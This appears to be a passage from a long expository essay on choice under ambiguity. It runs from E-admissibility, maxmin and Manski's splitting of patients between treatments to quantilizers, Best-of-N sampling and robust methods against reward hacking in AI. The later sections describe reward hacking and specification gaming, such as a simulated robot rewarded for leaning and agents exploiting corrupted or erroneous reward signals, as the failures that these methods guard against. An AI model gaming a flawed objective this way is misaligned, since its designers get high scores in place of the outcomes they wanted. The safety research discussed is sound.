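Schervish and colleagues relate this difference to the independence axiom. If two acts are not E-admissible, a mixture of them is not E-admissible either. A maxmin agent, by contrast, can reject two acts in favour of a sure payoff and then prefer a coin toss between them to that payoff. An agent can also combine the rules, as in Levi's full theory, which applies E-admissibility first and lets the agent consider security afterwards. If the agent measures security by the lowest expected utility, it must choose the fair coin when one is available, since the coin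 is the safest E-admissible option. But it never chooses the sure 0.4, even when there is no coin.

In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) defends E-admissibility with two menus that closely resemble the choice of at most one of Elga's bets. In one menu, the agent can accept a gamble that wins $55 if H is true and loses $45 otherwise, accept the same gamble on H being false, or refuse both. The other menu is the same except that each gamble wins $45 or loses $55. The agent considers every probability of H possible.

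Maximality permits all three options in both menus. E-admissibility forbids refusal in the menu with the larger prizes but permits it in the menu with the smaller prizes, where refusal is best if H has probability 1/2. Levi argues that maximality overlooks relevant information about the payoffs because it compares options only in pairs. Adding a coin toss between the gambles reveals the same information, since the toss has an expected payoff of $5 in both states when the prizes are larger and −$5 when they are smaller. So E-admissibility rules out, for an agent without a coin, exactly the options that maximality would rule out if the agent had one.

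Walley thought it reasonable to assume that agents can always randomise, which would make the dispute between the two rules largely verbal. Levi replies that menus rarely include every lottery. If they always did, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. This reply is persuasive where the agent has no randomising device whose result binds it, but it also weakens the case against refusing. If an agent without such a device refuses the larger gambles, it has not passed up any available option that is better in both states.

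Levi would still call the refusal a mistake. On his view, judging an option admissible when no permissible prior makes it optimal is like judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. The analogy assumes that choosing an option means judging it optimal under some prior. A maxmin agent chooses refusal for its guaranteed minimum, without judging it best under any prior. This defence fails if the agent has a binding coin, because using the coin guarantees more than refusing.

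### What the permissive rules do with Elga's bets

If Elga's agent chooses among all four plans at once, the three rules agree that it must not refuse both bets. The rules disagree again when the bets are offered one after the other. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality allow an agent to refuse them both, even when it foresees both bets and meets all the conditions for predicting a maxmin agent's choice.

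An agent can't work out from a permissive rule what it will do next. Suppose it gives itself an even chance of accepting B, whatever it does about A. Under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.9, A on its own loses $7.50 on average, so refusing A is best, and the agent refuses it. It may then evaluate B under the prior that gives H a probability of 0.1, and refuse B as well. Each refusal is E-admissible when the agent makes it, but the plan of refusing both never was. According to Elga, Levi accepts this consequence because he thinks a rational agent need not use the same prior in different decisions.

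Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, examines three proposals that do rule out refusing both bets. Sarah Moss has the agent act on one prior at a time and seldom switch, so it uses the same prior for two offers in quick succession. Susanna Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse A and indeterminate whether the agent may refuse B, but that the agent definitely may not refuse both. Rohan Sud has the agent look ahead and avoid any act in a sequence that is not best under any prior. All three forbid a sequence of choices that no single prior supports.

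Bradley objects that this also forbids Ellsberg's choices. Ellsberg's three-colour urn here holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, with a separate draw for each choice. Ambiguity-averse people prefer a bet on red to one on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No prior makes both choices strictly best. An agent who thinks all three colours are equally likely is indifferent in both choices, but a slightly larger prize for blue would then make it choose blue over red. Bradley writes that maxmin makes the Ellsberg choices mandatory. With a prize worth 1, the lowest expected value is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue in the first choice, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow" in the second.

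That holds only if the agent values the two choices separately, but to escape Elga's argument it had to value its bets together. Red followed by "blue or yellow" is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. If b is the unknown chance of blue, blue followed by "red or yellow" is worth b + (1 − b) = 1. A maxmin agent that foresees both choices is therefore indifferent between the two plans, and it takes the ambiguous bets if they both pay slightly more. Valuing the bets together keeps the agent from refusing a sure $5, but it also removes the agent's strict preference for Ellsberg's choices. As with Ellsberg's two urns, the agent keeps this preference if it does not expect the second question.

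### Paying not to learn

Elga conceded that the maxmin rule escapes the two-bet argument, but objected that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. He credits this result to Teddy Seidenfeld, whose 2004 article in *Synthese* compares maxmin with E-admissibility.

Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 1 if it has landed heads, or take a sure 0.4. The coin is independent of H, whose probability may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers it. Someone then offers to announce, for free, whether the coin and H "match", that is, whether the coin landed heads and H is true or it landed tails and H is false. If h is the probability of H, the probability of heads becomes h after a match and 1 − h after a mismatch. Either way, it could be as low as 0.1, so the agent switches to the sure 0.4. An agent that foresees this will pay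 up to 0.1 not to hear the announcement.

An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information of this kind, since it can ignore what it hears. E-admissibility does not require the agent to pay either. After each announcement, some priors favour the bet and others favour the sure 0.4, so the agent may keep the bet. If it expects to do so, it loses nothing by hearing the announcement. The maxmin rule does require the agent to pay to avoid the announcement, even though hearing it and keeping the bet would leave the agent better off however the coin landed.

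Chandler notes that Seidenfeld uses this behaviour as a criticism of maxmin. Mahtani replies that a flaw in one rule has to be weighed against the alternative of insisting that everyone has a sharp probability for everything. Foresight cannot remove this flaw as it did with Elga's bets. There, the agent learned nothing about H between the two offers and still held A when it was offered B. Here, the news changes the value of its only bet, and a maxmin agent that foresees the change can only pay to prevent it.

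## Dividing patients between treatments of unknown effect

Elga's agent could protect itself by holding two opposite bets. A planner who decides for a whole population can often do the same by giving some people one treatment and the rest another. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, by the economist Charles Manski (2009), illustrates this with an imaginary disease called X-pox. Everyone catches it, and everyone who goes untreated dies. Researchers know that one of two treatments, A and B, cures every patient and the other cures nobody, but they do not know which is which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial.

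A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody. If it gives A to a share s of patients and B to the rest, it saves a share s of the population if A works and 1 − s if B works. The smaller of these is largest when s is 1/2. An even split saves half the population for certain, so maximin strictly prefers it to treating everyone alike. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-act example, with a share of patients in place of the probability of heads. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue either for giving everyone the same treatment or for the split.

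### A split and a single coin toss

The agency could also toss one fair coin to choose a single treatment for everyone. Each patient would have the same even chance of survival as under a random split, but the community would either survive whole or die out. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005) notes in a footnote that a split fixes the share of patients who receive each treatment, whereas a mixed strategy in game theory makes the shares random. Even if the agency tosses a separate coin for each patient, the result is close to a fixed split. With 10,000 patients, the share who receive A will be between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

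If welfare is proportional to the number of survivors, state-by-state evaluation gives the split and the single coin the same value, 0.5. They differ if welfare is, for example, the square root of the share who survive, so that losing the last survivors is worse than losing the first. The split is then worth about 0.71 whichever treatment works, while the coin is still worth 0.5.

The main objections to Raiffa's coin do not apply to the split. Result-by-result evaluation makes the single coin worthless here, but it leaves the value of the split at 1/2 because the division is one act. The agency also does not need to bind itself to its plan in advance. Once it has given A to half of the patients, giving A to the others would risk every life, while giving them B guarantees that half of all the patients survive. It therefore still wants to complete the plan, just as Elga's agent wants bet B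 once it holds bet A. By contrast, if a single coin toss selects A for everyone, a maxmin agency that decides afresh would rather toss again or split.

An expected-utility maximiser never gains from choosing one treatment for everyone by lottery, whatever its welfare function, but it may gain from dividing patients. If welfare is proportional to survival, a planner with a single prior gains nothing by splitting, for the same reason that it gains nothing from a lottery. Manski shows that such a planner may split, however, if welfare is concave, meaning that each extra survivor adds less than the one before. Suppose that B works with probability 0.7 and welfare is the logarithm of the share who survive. The planner then gives B to 70 per cent of patients and A to 30 per cent. Dividing patients is therefore not in itself a sign of ambiguity aversion.

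### A known treatment and a new one

In X-pox, each treatment fails exactly when the other works. Planners more often have to compare a familiar treatment with a new one. Suppose that the old treatment cures 40 per cent of patients, and that the new one cures some unknown share b between 20 and 90 per cent. If a share s of patients receives the new treatment, the overall cure rate is

0.4·(1 − s) + b·s = 0.4 + (b − 0.4)·s.

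In the worst case, b is 0.2 and the cure rate is 0.4 − 0.2s. Under maximin, s is therefore 0 and everyone gets the old treatment. This holds even if the new treatment might cure everybody, as long as it might also be slightly worse than the old one. Manski calls the rule "ultra-conservative" for this reason.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, minimises the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in a given state. If b is 0.9, the best choice is to give everyone the new treatment, and each patient on the old one lowers expected cures by 0.5. If b is 0.2, each patient on the new treatment lowers expected cures by 0.2. Values of b in between cause smaller losses, so the largest regret is the larger of 0.5·(1 − s) and 0.2·s. As s rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal, at s = 0.5/0.7,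 or about 71 per cent.

| Share given the new treatment | Cure rate if b = 0.2 | Cure rate if b = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 71 per cent | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In general, let the old treatment have a known value W, and let the new one have a value between L and U, with W in between. Setting (U − W)·(1 − s) equal to (W − L)·s gives

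s = (U − W) / (U − L).

The two criteria differ because regret is measured against the best payoff in each state, which changes which options can hedge each other. The old treatment is a constant act, with the same cure rate in every state, so it cannot offset the new treatment's bad state when outcomes are measured in cures, and the problem has a saddle point in single acts. Under regret, the old treatment does badly only when the new one is better, and the new one does badly only when it is worse, so mixing them helps, as in the two-act example. An adversary maximising regret would give b = 0.9 a probability of 2/7 and b = 0.2 a probability of 5/7. The new treatment's expected cure rate would then be 0.4, the same as the old one's, and every split would have an expected regret of 0.14.

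Manski proves that, under a mild continuity condition, minimax regret always splits the population between two treatments when each is better than the other in some state. The welfare function only has to increase with the average outcome, though its shape affects the shares. With logarithmic welfare, the new treatment's share in the example falls from 71 to 53 per cent. The theorem does not extend to three treatments, because if a third treatment always did exactly as well as the best split of the other two, giving it to everyone would also minimise the largest regret.

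Adding a third treatment can also change how patients are divided, even if nobody receives it. Suppose it cures half of the patients if b is 0.2 and none if b is 0.9. The best possible cure rate in the first state rises from 0.4 to 0.5, so using the new treatment there causes more regret. Minimax regret now gives the new treatment to 57 per cent of patients, the old one to 43 per cent and the third to nobody. It is hard to see why a treatment that nobody receives should change the split between the other two. Maximin avoids this fault here, since it still gives everyone the old treatment, but it does so by ignoring how good the new treatment might be.

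Splitting has a further advantage when patients arrive over time, because giving everyone the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one. Manski proposes applying minimax regret again to each new group as evidence comes in. In one of his examples, pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average under the existing curriculum, and a new programme could produce any average from 0 to 4. Minimax regret assigns 32.5 per cent of the first group to the programme. As the results narrow the range over four years, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and then 100 per cent. The chance to learn is a reason to try both treatments, but not a reason to choose any particular shares. In X-pox, for example, treating a single patient first would reveal which treatment works.

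### When more data cannot settle the question

Suppose a trial took place abroad and the treatment's effect at home may differ from its effect there by up to k in either direction. Even a trial large enough to reveal the effect abroad exactly would only place the effect at home within a range. Econometricians therefore call the effect at home partially identified. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study such problems in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, assuming that the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

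They find that if the data can leave open whether the new treatment is better, every rule for responding to the data is undominated, including one that adopts the treatment after very bad results. Any change to a rule that improves outcomes if the treatment works at home worsens them if it does not, and the data cannot distinguish the two cases. By contrast, in a trial that would eventually reveal the effect, a theorem by Karlin and Rubin implies that a rule is dominated if it splits patients at more than one possible number of successes, provided welfare is proportional to the average outcome. Maximin is no more helpful than dominance in the example of the foreign trial, because it keeps the old treatment whatever the data.

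Minimax regret does use the data, and it calls for splitting patients between the treatments when k is more than about 1.25σ (exactly, √(π/2)·σ). Suppose σ is 1 and k is 4. The obvious rule gives everyone the new treatment if the estimated effect is positive and nobody if it is negative. If the true effect is −0.9 abroad and 3.1 at home, this rule withholds a good treatment 82 per cent of the time, for an expected regret of about 2.5. An optimal rule keeps the largest expected regret to 2. One such rule treats nobody if the estimate is below −4 and everybody if it is above 4, and the share treated rises linearly in between. At an estimate of 1, the share is 5/8, the same as in Manski's formula for an effect known to lie between −3 and 5.

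This rule is one of infinitely many optimal rules, so the criterion does not determine what share of patients to treat. Another optimal rule gives the treatment to about 91 per cent of patients at an estimate of 4 and never quite reaches everybody. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the straight-line rule because, within a broad class of optimal rules, it splits patients over the narrowest range of estimates. No rule that treats nobody below a cutoff and everybody above it is optimal in this example. A planner who refuses to split patients could imitate a lottery by letting irrelevant details of the data decide, but the researchers consider such rules unnatural because a better estimate could then lead the planner to withdraw the treatment.

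In this model, the share of patients who get the new treatment can also be read as the chance that a single patient, or the whole population, gets it. Reading it as a chance requires evaluating lotteries state by state, as statistical decision theory does. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, makes this explicit with an axiom that only the chance of each action in each state matters. Someone who evaluates each result of a lottery separately rejects that axiom, and can accept the mathematics for dividing patients between treatments but not for assigning treatment by a single coin toss.

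The case for splitting also depends on the planner caring about average outcomes. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023, revised January 2026) considers a planner who cares about a quantile, such as the median outcome. A split does not average the two treatments' medians. If it cures 40 per cent of patients, the median patient is not cured. Suppose that outcomes run from 0 to 1, and that the planner knows the old treatment's median and has a sample of results for the new one. Under minimax regret, the planner gives everyone the old treatment if its median is above 1/2, whatever the sample contains. If the median is below 1/2, giving everyone the new treatment is optimal, and if it is exactly 1/2, every rule is optimal.

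### Equal treatment

A split gives different treatments to people whom the planner cannot tell apart, which seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment. Manski replies that a random split does treat patients equally beforehand, because all have the same chance of receiving a given treatment, though not afterwards. Societies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards, as in tax law, but the United States has accepted equal chances in random tax audits, jury service, the Vietnam draft and the Green Card lottery. Clinical trials are a closer parallel, since medical ethics permits them only when doctors do not know which treatment is better.

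These precedents show that unequal results can be acceptable, but most of them differ from X-pox. An army that needs only some of the eligible men, or a country that issues a limited number of visas, cannot treat everyone alike without abandoning its policy, whereas the health agency can. Trials do resemble the agency's choice, but their subjects volunteer. Manski grants that a society may insist on equality afterwards and give up the benefits of splitting, and in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025) he still treats a preference for equal treatment as a separate ethical question. He also makes the political argument that people who favour different treatments may find it easier to compromise on shares than to agree on one treatment for all.

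The fairness objection does not apply to a single coin toss for all patients, because they have the same chances beforehand and get the same treatment afterwards. A planner who insists on both kinds of equality can therefore still use a lottery, but has to accept that it may select the useless treatment for everybody.

### Options that cannot be divided

Sometimes a split is impossible or pointless. Manski's example is climate policy, where a government can regulate some firms more strictly than others but everyone shares the resulting climate. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, ask when a random decision is strictly better than every fixed one. They consider decision makers who judge each option by its risk under the worst distribution in a set, using a measure of risk that need not be the expected loss. The measure must satisfy a few mild conditions: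 higher payoffs never increase the risk, adding a sure amount reduces it by that amount, and it varies continuously with the distribution of payoffs. If the set of distributions is rich enough, then for every such measure, a lottery strictly beats every fixed choice in some decision problem.

The proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, loses $1 if a ball of that colour is drawn and wins $1 otherwise. Whichever colour the player names, all the balls might be that colour, so the worst case is a certain loss. If the player picks the colour with a fair K-sided die, the chance of losing is 1/K whatever the urn contains. As K grows, this bet approaches a sure gain of $1, so with enough colours any measure of this kind ranks rolling the die above choosing a colour directly.

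The theorem guarantees that a lottery helps in some problem, but not in every problem. A maximin planner who must give all patients either the old treatment or the new one still chooses the old, and tossing a coin does not improve on that choice. Delage and colleagues also show that lotteries add nothing if the measure of risk never penalises diversification and the available options include every average of two others. Splitting patients between treatments provides these averages. A coin toss can therefore help an agency that must give all its X-pox patients the same treatment, but not one that can divide them equally.

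The gain can be large when the options are indivisible. In one of their examples, a manager must choose one of five projects whose chances of success are ambiguous. The total error in these chances is limited, so an adversary cannot spoil every project at once. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, while the best lottery, over three projects, guarantees $1.48 million. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) surveys later work that bounds such gains and identifies when choosing products by lottery strictly raises a seller's worst-case expected revenue.

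Unlike the agency that splits its patients, the manager may want to abandon the plan after the draw. Besides delegation, Delage and colleagues suggest announcing the plan in public or agreeing to a penalty for deviating from it. They claim that managers who already judge projects by the worst case may be accepting a lower guarantee than they need to if they consider only fixed choices. They do not argue against someone who rejects the worst-case criterion because of the temptation to abandon the plan.

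## The quantilizer as the best reply to hidden costs

A lottery raised the manager's guarantee because the adversary had only a limited amount of error to spread over the five projects. Jessica Taylor applied the same idea to AI design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit where Taylor worked, summarised the proposal on its website. MIRI's *New paper* describes a program tasked with winning money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Because the program's utility function leaves out something its owners care about, a thorough search for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well because of the omission.

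A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping the actions' relative odds. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, which takes the highest-scoring action, and with q = 1 it imitates the base distribution.

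### The worst hidden cost

Let b(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and U(a) its estimated utility. The action's true utility is U(a) − C(a), where C(a) is a nonnegative hidden cost. The designer does not know C but is confident that its average under the base distribution is at most k, perhaps because people already choose actions this way with tolerable results. Each possible cost function is a state, and the adversary may choose any that satisfies this bound.

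If the agent picks its action by a lottery p, its expected hidden cost is

Σ_a p(a)·C(a) = Σ_a [p(a)/b(a)]·b(a)·C(a) ≤ k · max_a [p(a)/b(a)].

The adversary can reach this limit by putting the whole cost on the action with the largest ratio. The worst-case cost of a strategy is therefore k times the largest factor by which the strategy raises any action's probability. An action that the base distribution never selects could have an unlimited hidden cost, so the agent must avoid it.

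A q-quantilizer multiplies each action's base probability by at most 1/q, so its expected cost is at most k/q. As MIRI puts it, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most ten times as much as the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on its cost has a higher estimated utility. If each action a can have a probability of at most b(a)/q, the agent does best by giving the maximum to the action with the highest estimated utility, then to the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the quantilizer, though the last action may get less than its maximum.

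This leaves the choice of q, which a maxmin agent can settle if it knows k. Suppose the adversary wants to hold every action's true utility down to v or less. It has to charge each action max(U(a) − v, 0), and the lower v is, the more this costs on average. The lowest v it can afford satisfies

E_b[max(U − v, 0)] = k.

Under these costs, no strategy is worth more than v. The agent can guarantee v by sampling from the base distribution restricted to actions with U above v. If those actions have total base probability q, their estimated utilities exceed v by k/q on average. The worst-case cost of the draw is also k/q, which leaves v. This quantilizer is therefore the agent's optimal lottery, and max(U − v, 0) is the least favourable cost. This proves the minimax theorem directly for this game.

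### Ten actions

Suppose ten actions have estimated utilities from 10 down to 1, all are equally likely under the base distribution, and k is 0.5. The hidden costs of the ten actions then add up to at most 5. The table gives the guarantee for an even lottery over the few actions with the highest estimated utilities.

| Actions in the lottery | Average estimated utility | Worst-case cost | Guarantee |
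|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Top two | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Top three | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Top four | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| All ten | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The best single action guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, because the whole cost might fall on it. An even lottery over the top three actions guarantees 9 − 0.5/0.3 = 7.33. No strategy can guarantee more, because under the least favourable costs, which are 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67 for these three actions and zero for the rest, each of the three has a true utility of 7.33 and the fourth action is worth 7.

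No option is worth more than 7.33 under those costs, so none is better than the lottery in every state. But an expected-utility maximiser who expected exactly those costs would be indifferent among the three actions and would not need the lottery.

Choosing the top action outright is not dominated either, because it is the best choice if the hidden costs are zero. So Wald's theorem gives no reason to prefer a quantilizer to a maximiser, and the preference comes from the maxmin rule. Dominance does matter if the agent also has a safe action worth 6, with no hidden cost. A maxmin agent that cannot randomise takes the safe action, but the lottery dominates it, as Raiffa's coin dominated the bet on white.

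The lottery is useful only for some problems. If k is below 0.1, the top action alone has the best guarantee, and if k is above 4.5, the agent should sample from all ten. A limit on individual costs can also make the lottery unnecessary. If the designer knows that no action's hidden cost exceeds 2, the top action guarantees 8. No lottery can do better, because an adversary can assign costs of 2 to the top action and 1 to the second, leaving no action worth more than 8. In this example, randomising helps only if the top action's cost could exceed 2.67.

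### Costs that respond to the draw

The adversary here sets the costs without knowing which action the agent will draw. If it could wait for the draw, it would put the whole cost of 5 on the selected action. The even lottery over the top three would then be worth 9 − 5 = 4, less than the 5 that the top action guarantees. A trading program might face such costs if rivals could see its order and exploit it. But if the cost comes from something the designer left out of U, the action's cost was fixed before the draw, and state-by-state evaluation is correct.

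The re-tossing problem from Raiffa's coin arises here too. An agent that draws the third action and then reapplies the maxmin rule sees that the action guarantees only 3, and wants to redraw. It would want to redraw even after drawing the top action, which guarantees 5. Redrawing also poses a new danger, because an agent that kept redrawing until it got the top action would be certain to take it, which would triple its worst-case cost.

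A quantilizer as Taylor defines it does not have this problem, because it has no maxmin preferences. The designer does the worst-case reasoning once, then the program draws an action and carries it out. Only the designer might be tempted to redraw, by running the program again if they dislike the selected action.

Repeated decisions raise the limit on hidden costs even when nobody redraws. If the agent faces the ten-action problem twice and draws independently each time, each pair of top-three actions has probability 1/9, compared with 1/100 under the base distribution. If a cost depends on the pair, its worst case is 11 times the base level, rather than 3.33 times as for a single decision. Over ten decisions the factor is about 169,000. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. The agent can restore the original limit by making one draw from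 the top three-tenths of complete plans, but ranking every possible plan soon becomes impractical. Otherwise the designer has to assume that the costs of separate decisions add up.

### Decisions in sequence

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy studied sequential decisions under an assumption of this additive kind. The agent moves among a finite number of situations, and its actions influence which one comes next. Each situation s yields a known reward R(s) and carries a hidden penalty P(s), which is never negative. A reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution, incurs an average penalty of at most η. Let z(s) be the expected share of time that the agent's policy spends in s, with later times counting for less, and let z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. In the resulting zero-sum game, the policy's guarantee is

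Σ_s z(s)·R(s) − η · max_s [z(s)/z₀(s)].

This is the earlier formula with shares of time in place of probabilities. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find the best policy by linear programming in polynomial time. The program needs one constraint for each situation that the reference policy visits, because each of the adversary's pure strategies puts the whole penalty on a single situation. The chosen policy must not enter situations that the reference policy never visits, because the penalty there could be unlimited.

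Ordinary planning problems of this type always have an optimal policy that does not randomise, but in Kosoy's game every optimal policy may have to be random. Suppose two rooms each yield a reward of 1, the reference policy spends half its time in each, and η is 0.2. An agent that stays in one room spends twice as long there as the reference policy does and can guarantee only 0.6. If the door locks behind the agent, it can do better only by choosing the room at random, and a fair coin guarantees 0.8. If it can walk back and forth, it can get practically the same guarantee without a lottery by alternating between the rooms, much as the health agency splits its patients.

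*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a related max-min method to training. The algorithm estimates how often the current policy reaches each situation, constructs the worst-case reward function from that estimate, and updates the policy against it. Kosoy's solution is exact, but this algorithm is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement.

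### What the designer knows about the hidden term

Taylor's result depends on the hidden term being a cost, but the utility function might also omit benefits. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Large hidden harms and benefits could cancel out under the base distribution, but a quantilizer might increase the harms without increasing the benefits.

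Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this precise. True performance is U + I, where the hidden term I may be positive or negative, and its average under human demonstrations is at least −k. The best strategy depends on the other limits the designer can put on I. For the ten actions with k = 0.5, Carey's theorems give these results:

| Limit on the hidden term | Best strategy | Guarantee |
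|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Even lottery over the top three | 7.33 |
| Never above 1 | Even lottery over the top five | 6 |
| Never below −2, no upper limit | Take the top action | 8 |
| Never below −6, no upper limit | Imitate the base distribution | 5 |
| No limit in either direction | Imitate the base distribution | 5 |

When I can be as high as 1, the adversary can give benefits to actions outside the lottery to offset larger costs inside it, keeping the average within its limit. The agent then has to stay closer to the base distribution. If the benefits have no limit, the adversary can put huge benefits on any actions the agent makes less likely than the base distribution does, and equally huge costs elsewhere, so only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

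With a lower limit of −c, the agent can guarantee 10 − c by taking the top action or 5 by imitating. Mixing the two guarantees only the weighted average of these values, so one of the pure strategies is always at least as good. A quantilizer that leaves out some actions is worse than the maximiser here, because the adversary can assign all the benefits to the omitted actions and −c to every action the quantilizer might draw.

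So the quantilizer is the best reply when the designer can rule out large hidden benefits but not large hidden costs. This assumption is reasonable for a narrow task in which U already includes most of the possible benefits. It is harder to believe for a system with wide influence, whose ordinary actions may have large effects, good or bad.

Early experiments tested the idea only roughly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considered agents that observe a falsely high reward in some situations. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in one of these situations. An agent that picks at random among many high-reward situations suffers only in proportion to the share of them that are corrupt.

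Carey then tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward instead of moving forward. The quantilizers were networks that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations. They achieved better true performance than reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent of demonstrations did much better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the hidden term was never positive and the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the networks only approximated the quantilizer and saw only samples from the base distribution. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence of the danger of maximising a bad score than of the value of the optimal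 lottery.

### Sampling rules for language models

Recent work on language models derives similar lotteries from different assumptions about error. In Best-of-N sampling, a common way to improve a model's answers, the model serves as the base distribution and generates N candidates. A second model, trained to predict quality, selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward. When N is large, the selected answer often scores highest because of an error in the predicted reward, a problem called reward hacking.

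Best-of-N is a lottery, since the candidates are random, and it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. In the ten-action problem, its best guarantee is 6.75, at N = 4, which is higher than the top action's guarantee but lower than the quantilizer's. As N grows beyond 4, the guarantee falls towards 5.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a limit on the mean squared error of the predicted reward under the base distribution. They prove that Best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point, and that even the best choice of N can leave an avoidable loss. If ε is the root mean squared error, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), where the best possible method has a loss of order ε. Their method draws each answer with probability proportional to

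b(a) · max(U(a) − λ, 0),

where U is the predicted reward and the threshold λ depends on how cautious the agent is. In tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of the new method did not fall.

The maxmin rule gives a lottery of the same form. If the adversary's limit is on the mean squared error, the value v of the game solves

E_b[max(U − v, 0)²] = ε²,

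which is the quantilizer's equation with a square in it. Suppose the limit is 1.4 in the ten-action problem. Then v is 7, and the optimal lottery picks the top three actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The top action alone guarantees only 6.26. The odds are uneven because squaring makes it expensive for the adversary to concentrate its error on one action, so the agent can afford to favour the best.

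Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive a quantilizer. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two answers is better. Their method maximises predicted reward minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base level. The penalty is as large as the range of rewards, so exceeding the limit never improves the objective, and the solution is to sample from the base distribution restricted to the top 1/M of answers. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they do not cite Taylor's paper. In practice, the method generates N candidates and returns one at random from the best N/M. The part of the loss due to reward errors grows with M, just as k/q grows as q shrinks, but it does not grow with N.

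This result usefully confirms Taylor's rule but gives only limited reason to use it. Sriraman and Block also show that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the goal is answers that win comparisons. They expect people to keep using Best-of-N unless they need a method that can't get worse as N increases.

Randomness added for another purpose can also limit reward hacking. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version of Best-of-N that adds noise to the selection to protect private data. If the reward errors are normally distributed, the expected error that ordinary Best-of-N exploits grows without limit as N increases, but with the noisy version it approaches a finite value.

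In the lower bounds of Huang and colleagues and of Sriraman and Block, an adversary chooses the true reward with full knowledge of the method but without knowing which answer the method will draw. Their optimality results therefore depend on state-by-state evaluation, as Taylor's do.

### A prior over the costs

A Bayesian can object that the designer should form a probability distribution over the hidden costs. Each action then has an expected cost, and the agent can take the action with the highest U(a) − E[C(a)]. The same two-line proof as before shows that no lottery is worth more than this action.

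The objection is correct for anyone who has such a prior, but its result depends heavily on the prior. A prior that treats all ten actions alike gives each an expected cost of 0.5, which makes the top action best, with an expected value of 9.5. This ignores the concern that an action may have the highest score because of what the score leaves out. A more suspicious designer might expect costs of 2.5, 1.67 and 0.67 for the top three. The top action is then worth 7.5 and the other two 7.33 each, so the Bayesian still takes the top action. The even lottery would lose only 0.11 on average by these estimates, and it guarantees 7.33, compared with 5 for the top action.

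A Bayesian can reply that any doubt about the prior belongs in the prior. The designer should average over all the costs it considers plausible, and some single action will again be best. This position is consistent, and no dominance argument can refute it, because the top action is undominated. The maxmin designer answers that this averaging adds information nobody has. The designer knows only a limit on the average cost, not which actions carry that cost.

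The Bayesian approach is stronger when the designer has evidence about where the errors are. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a model of where the predicted reward is unreliable to select answers pessimistically, instead of drawing them at random. If such a model is accurate, it gives the designer a separate limit on each action's hidden cost. The adversary then subtracts the maximum from every action's utility whatever the agent does, so the action with the highest remaining utility is optimal without a lottery. The quantilizer is for designers who lack this evidence.

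### Whether more thought can replace the lottery

The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that whenever a randomised method works, some non-randomised method works better, though it takes more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defended this principle in a series of blog posts in 2008. He argued that if noise improves a method, the method must have been doing something worse than random, and anyone who understands the mistake can correct it directly.

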